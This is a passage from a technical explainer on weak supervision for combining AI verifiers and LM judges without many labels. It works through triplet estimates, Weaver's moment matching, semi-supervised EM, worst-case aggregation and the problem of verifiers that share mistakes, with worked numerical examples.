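In the invented example, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The verifiers approve 54%, 50% and 46% of all responses. Verifiers 1 and 2 both approve 34.2%, compared with 0.54 × 0.50 = 27.0% if they were unrelated, so their covariance is 0.072. The other two covariances are 0.0576 for verifiers 1 and 3 and 0.048 for verifiers 2 and 3. Then:

*d*₁² = (0.072 × 0.0576) / (0.048 × 0.24) = 0.36

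This gives *d*₁ = 0.6, which matches the true difference, 0.9 − 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.5 for verifier 2 and 0.4 for verifier 3. Each verifier's false positive rate *f*ᵢ and true positive rate *t*ᵢ then follow from its approval rate *a*ᵢ, because *f*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ − *p* *d*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + (1 − *p*) *d*ᵢ. For verifier 1, the false positive rate is 0.54 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the true positive rate is 0.54 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.90.

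The square root doesn't determine the sign of *d*₁, which could also be −0.6, because reversing the signs of all three differences leaves every covariance unchanged. The observed verdicts would fit just as well if verifier 1 approved 18% of correct responses and 78% of incorrect ones. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most of the verifiers beat chance. A verifier that is worse than chance has a negative covariance with one that is better, so the covariances split the verifiers into two groups, and under this assumption the larger group is the one that beats chance. If a persuasive mistake fools most of the verifiers, this method will favor the wrong responses, and the developer won't be able to tell from the pairwise agreement.

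Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, built a weak-supervision system on such triplets. Because the system solves for the accuracies directly instead of improving them in small steps, it found the model's parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier systems. It uses raw agreement without subtracting the agreement expected by chance, which is valid if each source is equally accurate on both classes. Verifiers are often more accurate on one class than the other, so this shortcut can fail badly. For example, three verifiers that each approve 90% of responses at random agree with each other exactly as often as three that are each right 90% of the time. Subtracting chance agreement would correctly identify the random verifiers as useless, because their covariances are zero.

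These calculations also assume that we know the covariances exactly. For verifiers that approve about half of all responses, a covariance measured on *N* independent responses has a typical error of about 0.25/√*N*. This is 0.011 for 500 responses, nearly a quarter of the smallest covariance in the example, and about 0.001 for the 50,000 responses that Saad-Falcon and colleagues generated for MATH500. The real error is larger because responses to the same query are not independent. If verifiers 2 and 3 barely beat chance, the formula for *d*₁ divides by a covariance close to zero, so a small error in that covariance can change *d*₁ greatly.

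### What happens if the class balance is wrong?

The calculation needed a value for *p*. Suppose the developer believes 60% of responses are correct when the true figure is 40%. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is still 0.24, so the three differences stay at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The error rates change because the developer splits the same approvals differently between correct and incorrect responses. The weights in the table are those naive Bayes would give each verifier's approval.

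| Verifier | True positive rate, *p* = 0.4 | False positive rate, *p* = 0.4 | Weight, *p* = 0.4 | True positive rate, *p* = 0.6 | False positive rate, *p* = 0.6 | Weight, *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.04 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.23 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.69 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.76 |

With the wrong class balance, every error rate is off by at least 0.08, but the weights change much less and keep their order. All eight possible combinations of verdicts also keep their order, so the developer would pick the same response for every query. The probabilities are less reliable. If only verifier 1 approves a response, the true chance that it is correct is 0.20, but the formula gives 0.54, so a developer who accepts anything above one half would accept it.

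The value 0.6 is a special case because it leaves *p*(1 − *p*) unchanged. Other wrong values of *p* rescale all the differences by a common factor, which preserves their order. Some wrong values can also be detected because they produce impossible rates. For example, setting *p* to 0.2 gives verifier 1 a true positive rate of 1.13.

The order of the naive Bayes weights is less reliable, because these weights depend on both error rates, not just their difference. Suppose we add a strict fourth verifier that approves 50% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones. Its true weight is 2.20, below verifier 1's 3.04. With *p* set to 0.6, its estimated false positive rate falls from 10% to 2% and its weight rises to 3.57, while verifier 1's weight falls to 2.78. A rough estimate of the class balance is therefore safest when the verifiers approve similar shares of responses.

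Pairwise agreement can't correct the developer's mistake, because both columns of error rates in the table reproduce the three approval rates and the three covariances exactly. Adding more verifiers would only add more equations of the same kind. However, all three verifiers approve together on 21.8% of responses if *p* is 0.4 and 20.6% if it is 0.6. EM can use that difference because it works with complete combinations of verdicts, but noise or a small departure from independence can easily hide a gap of 1.2 percentage points. Many methods instead require the class balance as an input, which a few labels can supply. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) lists it as a required input for two of the best-known successors to data programming, including the triplet method.

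### How Weaver prepares the verdicts

Weaver first rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use either the lowest and highest scores or the 5th and 95th percentiles as the end points. Using percentiles prevents a single extreme score from compressing the rest into a narrow range.

Weaver's equations use approvals and rejections, so it then binarises the reward models' scores, using the labelled set to choose the threshold. In one set of experiments, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried 19 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on labelled responses. Using 0.5 would be simpler, but it would approve nearly every response if a reward model scored most of them above 0.7.

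Next, Weaver drops verifiers that approve too many or too few responses. What counts as too many depends on the class balance:

- If between 20% and 80% of responses are correct, it drops verifiers that approve less than 20% or more than 80%.
- If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops verifiers that approve more than 80%.
- If more than 80% are correct, it drops verifiers that approve less than 20%.

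If half of all responses are correct and a verifier approves 99% of them all, it must approve at least 98% of the incorrect ones, so its *d* cannot exceed 0.02. But if 99% of responses are correct, a verifier that approves 99% could be perfect. Dropping verifiers also helps with the sign problem if it removes more bad verifiers than good ones, because the method works only when most of the remaining verifiers beat chance.

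### How much does dropping verifiers help?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared four versions of Weaver on responses from a 70B model. The table gives selection accuracy.

| Verifiers dropped | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 52.0% | 91.1% | 84.2% | 79.4% |
| Those that reject nearly everything | 93.4% | 60.6% | 91.7% | 91.0% | 84.2% |
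| Those that approve nearly everything | 83.4% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Both | 90.8% | 72.7% | 92.4% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

Dropping both kinds raised the average by 5.8 points. The paper's text reports a 12.5% improvement, which does not match these averages. Almost all of the gain comes from GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose by 20.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, it rose by 1.3 points or less.

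The benchmark results fit the arithmetic. On MATH500 and MMLU Pro, where 78% and 70% of responses are correct, a verifier that approves most responses may be accurate, and dropping only such verifiers lowered scores by 7.0 and 5.8 points respectively. Weaver did best on both benchmarks when it dropped only the verifiers that reject nearly everything. On GPQA Diamond, where 43% of responses are correct, the verifiers that approve nearly everything caused most of the harm to performance.

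This also suggests that the 80% cut-off is too crude. Under the stated rules, MATH500 falls just inside the range where Weaver drops both kinds, but dropping only one kind scored 2.6 points higher. Choosing the best version for each benchmark would raise the average to 87.4%, but a developer with labels on five problems would struggle to identify the best version.

### Matching the observed agreement

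With the remaining verdicts, Weaver estimates each verifier's true and false positive rates by moment matching. For every pair of verifiers, it records the share of responses that both approve, that both reject, and that only one or the other approves. The model predicts each of these shares from the class balance and the error rates. For example, the predicted share that verifier *i* approves and verifier *j* rejects is:

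*p* *t*ᵢ(1 − *t*ⱼ) + (1 − *p*) *f*ᵢ(1 − *f*ⱼ)

Weaver estimates the error rates by minimising the sum of the squared differences between the observed and predicted shares, plus the squared differences between each verifier's observed and predicted overall approval and rejection rates. If all these differences were zero, the covariances would match too, so the method uses the same information as the triplet calculation.

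The minimisation uses gradient descent, which starts with initial error rates and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that reduces the total fastest. Suppose all three verifiers in the invented example start with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.3. The model predicts that every pair will jointly approve 31.0% of responses. The observed figures are 34.2% for verifiers 1 and 2, 30.6% for 1 and 3, and 27.8% for 2 and 3. The first adjustment therefore raises the true positive rate of verifier 1 and lowers that of verifier 3.

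The triplet formula gives the answer directly when there are only three verifiers. With 33, each verifier belongs to 496 triplets, and on real data these give 496 different answers. Fu and colleagues take the mean or median over triplets, whereas Weaver fits all the pairs together. If Weaver kept all 33 verifiers, it would estimate 66 error rates from 528 pairs and 33 approval rates. No set of error rates will match all of these figures, partly because of noise and partly because real verifiers are not conditionally independent. The result is therefore the closest overall fit, and a group of verifiers that share the same mistakes can skew it in their direction.

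Finally, Weaver puts the estimated error rates and the class balance into the naive Bayes formula and, for each query, returns the response most likely to be correct.

### What the labels do and do not do

Weaver uses labels to set the class balance and the thresholds, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues write in their plain-language account that it combines verifiers "without labeled data". It does not use labels to count how often each verifier is right, so its weights are not fitted to them. With 33 verifiers, naive Bayes would learn 67 numbers from labels, and Weaver gets 66 of them from agreement between verifiers.

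The labels still influence the weights indirectly, through the thresholds and the class balance. The thresholds determine which responses each verifier approves, which in turn affects every covariance. The class balance determines which verifiers Weaver drops and how it divides a verifier's approvals between correct and incorrect responses. A poor labelled set can therefore produce poor weights, even though no weight comes from counting labels.

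Before running Weaver, Saad-Falcon and colleagues also used some labels from the benchmarks' training sets to find and exclude reward models that ranked responses no better than chance. Screening them out makes it much safer to assume that most of the verifiers beat chance. A developer working on a new kind of question, with no training set for screening verifiers, would have to rely more heavily on that assumption.

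Labels on only five problems give a rough estimate of the class balance for MATH500. The 70B model solved 61% of the problems at least nine times out of ten and 7% of them less than one time in ten. Because problems vary this much, an average over five of them will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. An error of this size can make the probabilities unreliable without changing which response is chosen, as in the invented example.

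### One set of error rates for all queries?

Weaver gives each verifier a single true positive rate and a single false positive rate, although most verifiers do better on easy queries than on hard ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues divided the queries into equal groups by difficulty and fitted Weaver separately to each. They measured difficulty from the true labels, so the experiment tested the idea but did not give developers a method they could use directly.

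For the 70B model, splitting the problems into five groups by difficulty lowered average selection accuracy from 85.8% to 79.3%, and accuracy on MATH500 from 93.4% to 81.2%. The covariance identity suggests a reason. When 78% of responses are correct, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.17, but in a group of easy problems with 98% correct it is only 0.02. The agreement that carries information about the verifiers therefore shrinks almost ninefold, and each group has only a fifth of the responses for measuring it. Since the model solved 61% of MATH500 problems at least nine times out of ten, about three of the five groups would have consisted of such easy problems.

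The 8B model gained more from these changes than the 70B model. Grouping the queries and tuning one threshold per group raised its average from 70.0% to 74.8%, and giving each reward model its own threshold raised it to 77.0%. The corresponding figures for the 70B model were 87.7%, 88.7% and 89.0%. The 8B model solved only 15% of MATH500 problems at least nine times out of ten, so fewer of its groups would have had no incorrect responses. Its verifiers were also smaller and varied more from query to query, which left more for separate error rates and thresholds to correct.

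## What other methods use labelled and unlabelled answers together?

Weaver uses its labels only lightly, and most weak-supervision methods use none. None of the six general methods for combining yes-or-no sources in the survey by Zhang and colleagues takes labelled examples as input.

Older statistical work offers three ways to use labelled and unlabelled answers together. Expectation–maximisation (EM) can keep the known labels fixed while it estimates the rest. A developer can estimate each verifier's accuracy twice, once from the labels and once from how often the verifiers agree, and average the two estimates. Worst-case aggregation uses the labels to bound each verifier's error rate, then picks the verdicts that would do best under the least favourable true labels those bounds allow.

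### Expectation–maximisation with known labels

Dawid and Skene's version of EM guesses the label of every response. Nigam, McCallum and colleagues (1999), in *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*, adapted EM to sort documents by topic when a few labels are known. Applied to verifiers, their method starts with the error rates that naive Bayes gets from the labelled set and then repeats two steps:

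1. **E-step.** For each unlabelled response, use the current error rates to calculate *q*, the naive Bayes probability that it is correct. Labelled responses keep their true value of 1 or 0.
2. **M-step.** Recalculate the class balance and every error rate from all the responses, counting an unlabelled response as *q* of a correct one and 1 − *q* of an incorrect one.

With add-one smoothing, the M-step sets a verifier's true positive rate to:

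(1 + correct labelled responses it approves + *λ* × sum of *q* over unlabelled responses it approves) / (2 + all correct labelled responses + *λ* × sum of *q* over all unlabelled responses)

The false positive rate has the same form, with incorrect responses in place of correct ones and 1 − *q* in place of *q*. The factor *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much an unlabelled response counts. When *λ* is 0, the method is ordinary naive Bayes on the labelled set, and when it is 1, unlabelled responses count as much as labelled ones.

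Logistic regression cannot use unlabelled responses this way, because a response without a label gives it nothing to fit.

### One round by hand

In the earlier example with 20 labels, verifier B approved half of the correct responses and half of the incorrect ones, so naive Bayes gave it no weight. Verifier C had a smoothed true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.14. Suppose the developer leaves out verifier A and adds 100 unlabelled responses. Since B has no weight yet, the first E-step depends only on C.

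| Verdicts | Unlabelled responses | Probability correct | Counted as correct | Counted as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C approve | 32 | 0.79 | 25.2 | 6.8 |
| Only B approves | 18 | 0.13 | 2.4 | 15.6 |
| Only C approves | 10 | 0.79 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Neither approves | 40 | 0.13 | 5.4 | 34.6 |

With *λ* = 1, the M-step adds these counts to the labelled ones. B's true positive rate becomes (1 + 4 + 25.2 + 2.4) / (2 + 8 + 40.9) = 0.64, and its false positive rate becomes (1 + 6 + 6.8 + 15.6) / (2 + 12 + 59.1) = 0.40. The weight on B's approval rises from 0 to 0.98, while C's stays at about 3.18. In the next E-step, a response that both verifiers approve is correct with probability 0.86, and one that only C approves is correct with probability 0.69.

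B gains weight because it tends to approve the same responses as C, which the labels showed to be a good verifier. The increase is justified if B detects correctness and was unlucky on the labelled responses, but not if B and C merely make the same mistakes. A smaller *λ* limits the increase. At *λ* = 0.1, B's weight rises only to 0.35.

### When unlabelled data helps and when it hurts

Nigam and colleagues found large gains from adding unlabelled data when labels were scarce. On posts from 20 internet newsgroups, adding 10,000 unlabelled posts to 300 labelled ones raised accuracy from 52% to 66%. Naive Bayes needed 2,000 labels to reach 70%, while EM, which also used the unlabelled posts, needed 600.

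On university web pages, adding 2,500 unlabelled pages raised accuracy from 40% to 55% when there were 4 labelled pages, but lowered it from 81% to 79% when there were 240. Nigam and colleagues then chose *λ* by cross-validation, testing each value on labelled pages left out of the counts. This cut the unlabelled pages' share of the total weight from 91% to 5% and brought accuracy to 82%, which was not significantly better than ignoring the unlabelled pages.

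Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, explain how this can happen even when EM finds the best possible fit. If *s* is the share of responses with labels, then with enough data the method maximises:

*s* × average log-probability of labels and verdicts together + (1 − *s*) × average log-probability of the verdicts alone

If the model is right, the same error rates maximise both parts, and unlabelled data only makes the estimates more precise. If the model is wrong, the two parts can be maximised by different error rates. Adding unlabelled responses lowers *s* and moves the estimates towards the error rates that best fit the verdicts, which may not be the ones that best predict correctness.

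For example, suppose half of all responses are correct. Verifiers 1 and 2 always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while verifier 3 makes mistakes independently of them and is right 90% of the time. With enough labels, naive Bayes counts the duplicated verdict twice but still gives verifier 3 more weight than the other two combined, so it always follows verifier 3 and is right 90% of the time.

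Without labels, a model that assumes conditional independence can fit the fact that verifiers 1 and 2 never disagree only by treating both as perfect. Its best fit to the verdicts therefore counts every response they approve as correct, and accuracy falls to 70%. As unlabelled responses increasingly outnumber labelled ones, EM moves from the solution that fits the labels towards this one.

Changing the model can work better than turning down *λ*. When Nigam and colleagues classified news articles as on a given topic or not, basic EM did worse than naive Bayes on six of ten topics. EM beat naive Bayes on nine of the ten when they modelled the off-topic articles as several kinds, each with its own word frequencies, although they chose the number of kinds with hindsight. Incorrect responses may also come in several kinds, such as arithmetic slips and confident misreadings of the question, each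 wrongly accepted by different verifiers.

### Tests of EM with language models

Language-model judges are likely to violate EM's independence assumption. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists shared training data, architectures and prompts as reasons judges may make the same mistakes.

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) tested EM, with human labels held fixed, on language models' verdicts about compliance with accounting standards, using budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 labels. According to the paper, at small budgets the labelled items were a negligible fraction of the data the M-step was fitting. They were also unrepresentative, because humans labelled only items where the models disagreed. Giving unlabelled items less weight could address the first problem but not the second, since error rates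 measured on the hardest items do not apply to the rest.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) relied less on labels. It combined two language-model classifiers by EM and used 400 human annotations to set the starting error rates. These starting rates matter because the verdicts of two classifiers alone don't determine their error rates.

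Neither study chose the best of several responses to a query. On Weaver's verifier data, Lee and colleagues found that Dawid and Skene's EM scored below FUSE, but they ran EM without labels, so we don't know how well it would select responses with the labels that Weaver has. On MATH500, labels on five problems would cover 500 of the 50,000 responses, so with *λ* = 1 the unlabelled responses would have 99% of the weight. I would start with a much smaller *λ* and leave out whole problems in cross-validation, because responses to the same problem are too similar to split fairly between training and validation.

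### Averaging two estimates of each verifier's accuracy

In *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) estimate each verifier's accuracy twice, once by counting its mistakes on labelled examples and once by applying the triplet formula to unlabelled ones. They then average the two estimates and use the result in naive Bayes.

The labelled estimate is right on average but noisy, and more labels reduce the noise. The unlabelled estimate has little noise when there are thousands of responses, but it is biased if the verifiers are not conditionally independent, and adding responses does not reduce that bias.

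Suppose three verifiers are each right 80% of the time, whether or not the response is correct. If their mistakes were unrelated, each pair would agree on 68% of responses. Verifiers 1 and 2 share some mistakes and agree on 73%. Agreement minus disagreement is then 0.46 for that pair and 0.36 for the other two pairs. The triplet formula for verifier 1 gives:

√(0.46 × 0.36 / 0.36) = 0.68

This is the share of verdicts that are right minus the share that are wrong, so verifier 1 appears to be right 84% of the time. Verifier 2 gets the same inflated figure, while verifier 3, which shares no mistakes with the other two, appears to be right only 77% of the time. These estimation errors would remain even with a million unlabelled responses.

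With 100 independent labels, the labelled estimate is typically off by 4 percentage points, about the same as the bias in the unlabelled estimate for verifier 1. The best weighted average of the two estimates gives them roughly equal weight and is typically off by 2.8 points. With 400 labels, the best weight on the unlabelled estimate falls to about a fifth.

The best weight depends on the bias, which a developer does not know. Chen and colleagues use a James–Stein estimator, which moves the labelled estimates towards the unlabelled ones, but by less when the two sets of estimates are further apart than sampling noise would explain.

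### How many unlabelled responses is one label worth?

Chen and colleagues answer this by comparing upper bounds on the error that each kind of data leaves. Let *m* be the number of verifiers, *d* the number of pairs that are not conditionally independent, and *ε* the size of the largest such dependence. The constants *c* and *k* depend on how good the verifiers are. Leaving out smaller terms, and the error that naive Bayes makes in both cases by ignoring dependence, the bounds are:

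- *m* / (2*n*) with *n* labelled examples
- *cm* / *N* + *kεd* / *m* with *N* unlabelled examples

Setting these equal shows that one label is worth about 2*c* + 2*kεdN* / *m*² unlabelled examples. (The paper's formula has *m* in place of *m*², but its own bounds imply *m*².) If the verifiers are conditionally independent, *d* is zero and this ratio is constant; it was less than five in Chen and colleagues' simulations. If some verifiers are dependent, the ratio grows with *N*, because extra unlabelled examples become less useful but labels don't. Even unlimited unlabelled data is then worth only a fixed number of labels, about 105 for estimating verifier 1's accuracy in the example above.

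Estimating a verifier's accuracy from every possible triplet that includes it and taking the median can remove part of the bias without labels, because a minority of extreme estimates from dependent pairs have little effect on the median. This works if most triplets contain only conditionally independent verifiers, but many small dependencies can still shift the median.

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on movie reviews, using rules that looked for positive or negative words. They measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 that is high when a method finds most of the positive reviews and includes few negative ones. With 40,000 unlabelled reviews, the plain triplet method scored 64.8 and the median version scored 68.1. The table shows how adding labels changed the median version's score.

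| Labelled reviews | Labels only | Labels and unlabelled reviews combined |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| 80 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| 120 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| 200 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| 400 | 70.8 | 71.0 |

The plain method scored as well as about 40 labels would alone, so each label was as useful as roughly 1,000 unlabelled reviews. The median version matched about 95 labels, or one label for every 420 reviews. With 80 or more labels, combining both kinds of data beat using either alone, but by 400 labels the gain over labels alone was only 0.2 points. With 40 labels, the combination did worse than the unlabelled estimate alone.

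Keyword rules are much simpler than language-model verifiers, so these exchange rates may not hold for verifiers. The method would still be easy to try with Weaver, because a developer who has labelled responses to set thresholds can use the same labels to count each verifier's mistakes.

### Preparing for the worst case

*Optimally Combining Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Balsubramani and Freund, 2015) describes a method that, unlike EM and the triplet method, assumes nothing about how verifiers' mistakes are related. The method uses labels only to set an upper limit on each verifier's error rate. It then considers every set of true labels for the unlabelled responses that is consistent with these limits, and chooses the verdicts with the lowest worst-case error.

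One of their examples, restated in terms of verifiers, has six responses and six verifiers. Verifiers A1, A2 and A3 are each wrong on at most two responses. The other three, the B verifiers, give identical verdicts and are each wrong on at most one response.

| Response | A1 | A2 | A3 | Each B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | reject | approve | approve | approve |
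| 3 | approve | reject | approve | approve |
| 4 | approve | reject | approve | approve |
| 5 | approve | approve | reject | approve |
| 6 | approve | approve | reject | reject |

The A verifiers can make at most six mistakes between them. Exactly one of them rejects each response, so a correct response accounts for one mistake and an incorrect response for two. All six responses must therefore be correct, since even one incorrect response would bring the total above six. The B verifiers wrongly reject response 6, and so does a majority vote of all six verifiers. A vote of the A verifiers alone judges every response correctly. Although they are less accurate, the A verifiers are more useful together because they make their mistakes on different responses.

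In general, there are far too many possible truths to check one by one. Balsubramani and Freund prove that the best verdicts come from a weighted sum of the verifiers. Write each verdict as +1 or −1, and let *b*ᵢ be 1 minus twice the limit on verifier *i*'s error rate. The method finds the weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative, that maximise:

*V* = sum of *b*ᵢ*w*ᵢ − average over unlabelled responses of the amount by which the size of the weighted sum exceeds 1

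The first part rewards putting weight on verifiers that did well on the labels. The second penalises putting weight on many verifiers that give the same verdict. Copying a verifier therefore gains nothing, because the copies can only share the weight the original would have had. In the example, a weight of 1 on each A verifier makes every weighted sum equal 1, so there is no penalty and *V* = 3 × ⅓ = 1.

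The method approves a response if its weighted sum is at least 1 and rejects it if the sum is at most −1. For sums in between, it chooses at random, with a probability that depends on the sum. Its expected error rate is guaranteed to be at most (1 − *V*)/2, which is zero in the example. This limit is never higher than the lowest limit on any single verifier's error rate, however the verifiers' mistakes are related. *Optimal Binary Classifier Aggregation for General Losses* (2015) extends the approach to other measures of error, including log loss, which scores probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

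### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee holds only if the limits are correct, so each limit must include a margin for sampling error. For 33 verifiers and a 5% chance that any limit is wrong, a standard bound gives a margin of about 19 percentage points with 100 independent labels and 6 points with 1,000. A verifier that was wrong on 25 of 100 labelled responses could have an error rate as high as 44%. With 20 labels, the margin is 42 points, which makes the limits nearly useless.

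The method also protects against sets of true labels that are possible but very unlikely. Balsubramani and Freund acknowledge in *Scalable Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Classifiers* (2015) that the method's practical performance "can still be mediocre", because real data is often easier than the worst case. They improve it by adding classifiers that vote on only some examples, each with its own error limit. A developer could likewise set separate error limits for a verifier on algebra and geometry, but would need enough labels for each.

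Like Ng and Jordan's result, the guarantee is about the share of wrong verdicts, not about selection accuracy.

### Guarantees for a majority vote

In *Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources With Performance Guarantees*, Mazzetto, Sam and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of reasoning to choose a small group of sources and take their majority vote. They prove that if we know only the sources' error rates, no rule can guarantee better accuracy than the best single source. Measuring how often the sources disagree, which requires no labels, can improve this guarantee.

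To find the worst case for a group of *k* verifiers, their method lists all 2^*k* patterns of which verifiers are right and which are wrong. It then finds the pattern probabilities that make the majority wrong as often as possible while matching each verifier's error rate and each pair's rate of disagreement. This optimisation problem is a linear program with one unknown for each pattern, so it has 8 unknowns for three verifiers and about 8.6 billion for 33.

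For three verifiers, there is a formula. If each has error rate *e* and each pair disagrees on a share *D* of responses, the majority's worst-case error is:

- *e* + *D*/2 if *D* is at most *e*
- 3(*e* − *D*/2) if *D* is greater than *e*

In the earlier example, three verifiers were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, and their majority was right 78.4% of the time. Each pair disagreed on 42% of responses. Using only that figure and the error rates, without assuming independence, the formula guarantees that the majority is right at least 73% of the time, about five points lower. If each pair disagreed on only 20% of responses, the guarantee would fall to 60%, below the 70% of a single verifier. The majority is guaranteed to do at least as well as one verifier only if the disagreement rate *D* is at least four thirds of the error rate *e*, or 40% here.

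With 33 verifiers, a developer could apply the three-verifier formula to all 5,456 trios and keep the one with the best guarantee. Mazzetto and colleagues also build larger groups by repeatedly adding the pair of sources that most reduces the worst-case error.

They compared these methods with a semi-supervised version of Dawid and Skene's model on 45 tasks that each involved telling two kinds of animal apart in photographs. The sources were detectors for attributes such as stripes and flippers. On the 20% of tasks with the weakest sources, growing groups by pairwise disagreement reached 85.5% accuracy, against 80.0% for Dawid and Skene's model. On the 20% with the strongest sources, Dawid and Skene's model was slightly more accurate, at 99.0% against 98.3%.

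These results used half of the images as labelled data. With fewer labels, the advantage on the hardest tasks was larger, averaging 15 points across the amounts tested. However, the estimated error rates were sometimes so poor that no possible set of true labels fitted both them and the observed disagreements, and the method had to skip those groups.

There is some evidence against keeping only a few language-model judges, which differ from attribute detectors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a limited set of labels was usually better used to calibrate a whole panel of judges than to rank them by accuracy and drop the worst. The finding does not apply directly to the method of Mazzetto and colleagues, because they choose sources by disagreement as well as accuracy. But it suggests comparing any chosen trio with a weighted combination of all the verifiers before discarding the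 other 30.

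## What goes wrong when verifiers make the same mistakes?

Methods that learn from agreement assume that correctness is the only reason verifiers agree more often than chance. But verifiers often share training data, base models and prompts, and LM judges also share biases. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on combining judges, lists biases towards long answers and towards answers with citations, numbers or a confident tone. Two judges that reward length will approve the same long, wrong answers, and a method like Weaver will count this as evidence that both are accurate.

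### A copied verifier

In the earlier three-verifier example, 40% of responses are correct, and the verifiers' true differences *d* between true and false positive rates are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose we replace verifier 3 with an exact copy of verifier 2. Verifier 1 has the same covariance with both, 0.072. The covariance between verifier 2 and its copy is simply the variance of verifier 2's verdicts. It approves half of all responses, so this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The triplet formula then gives:

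*d*₁² = (0.072 × 0.072) / (0.25 × 0.24) = 0.086, so *d*₁ = 0.29

*d*₂² = (0.072 × 0.25) / (0.072 × 0.24) = 1.04, so *d*₂ = 1.02

No verifier can have a *d* above 1, and this one would need a true positive rate of 1.11. The apparent skill of Verifier 1, the better verifier and the only independent one, falls by half.

Keeping every rate between 0 and 1 does not solve the problem. If the fit must still match the approval rates, the closest fit gives the copied verifier a true positive rate of 1 and verifier 1 a *d* of 0.36. A true positive rate of 1 implies that any response the copied verifier rejects is incorrect, so verifier 1 can never outvote the pair. Given one response that only verifier 1 approves and another that only the pair approves, the method picks the second, even though its true chance of being correct is 20%, compared with 36% for the first.

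A developer who sees an impossible value can tell that something is wrong, but partial copying may produce no such sign. Suppose verifier 3 repeats verifier 2's verdict on a random share of responses and otherwise judges independently, with the same error rates as verifier 2. That share equals the correlation between their verdicts among responses with the same label.

| Share of verdicts copied | Estimated *d* of verifier 1 (true value 0.60) | Estimated *d* of verifiers 2 and 3 (true value 0.50) |
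|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 6% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.29 | 1.02 |

Copying 6% of verdicts is enough to make the verifiers look equally good. At 30%, their order is clearly reversed, but every estimated error rate is still plausible. One copied pair does less harm among 33 verifiers because Weaver fits all 528 pairs together. Ten similar verifiers account for 45 of those pairs and are much harder to outweigh.

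### What labels change

Labels prevent the false estimates, but naive Bayes can still choose the wrong response. In the exact-copy example, with enough labels, it estimates the error rates correctly but still counts the duplicated verdict twice. The pair gets a total weight of 4.47, against 3.04 for verifier 1, so naive Bayes chooses the response that only the pair approves.

Logistic regression counts the verdict only once, with a total weight of about 2.23, so it picks the right response. The usual penalty on squared weights splits this weight equally between the two copies. The split halves the penalty on the total weight, so when labels are few, logistic regression shrinks a duplicated verifier's total weight less than it would shrink a single verifier's weight.

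It also needs enough labels to learn that verifier 1 deserves more weight than the pair. The useful evidence comes from responses on which verifier 1 and the pair disagree, about 36% of the total. A labelled set of 20 responses would contain about seven of these, far too few to distinguish a 36% chance of being correct from a 20% chance. The developer would need about 340 independent labels before the difference was twice its typical sampling error.

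### How correlated are real verifiers?

Dependence between verifiers may be a larger problem than their average correlation suggests. Lee and colleagues found large positive and negative correlations among both correct and incorrect responses, in the same data for which Saad-Falcon and colleagues report average correlations of only 0.02 to 0.04 between pairs of verifier scores.

Both findings can be right, because positive and negative correlations cancel in an average. Suppose 33 verifiers form 528 pairs, of which 100 have a correlation of 0.5, 70 have a correlation of −0.5 and the rest have zero correlation. The average is 0.03, although almost a third of the pairs are strongly dependent.

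Cancellation can also happen within a single pair. When correct and incorrect responses are mixed together, the covariance identity used by Weaver gains two terms:

covariance = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*₁*d*₂ + *p* × (covariance among correct responses) + (1 − *p*) × (covariance among incorrect responses)

Two useful verifiers have a positive first term, so if they are independent once correctness is known, their verdicts should have a correlation clearly above zero. Verifiers 1 and 2 in the original example are independent in this sense, and their correlation is 0.29. Negative dependence in the other two terms can cancel the first. If half of all responses are correct and each verifier approves half, an average correlation of 0.03 would fit either independent verifiers with a balanced accuracy of only about 0.59 or better verifiers whose negative dependence cancels most of the first term.

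The dependence seems to matter in practice. Lee and colleagues tried an older label-free method that assumes conditional independence on the same data, and it did worse than the naive ensemble in 7 of 10 settings.

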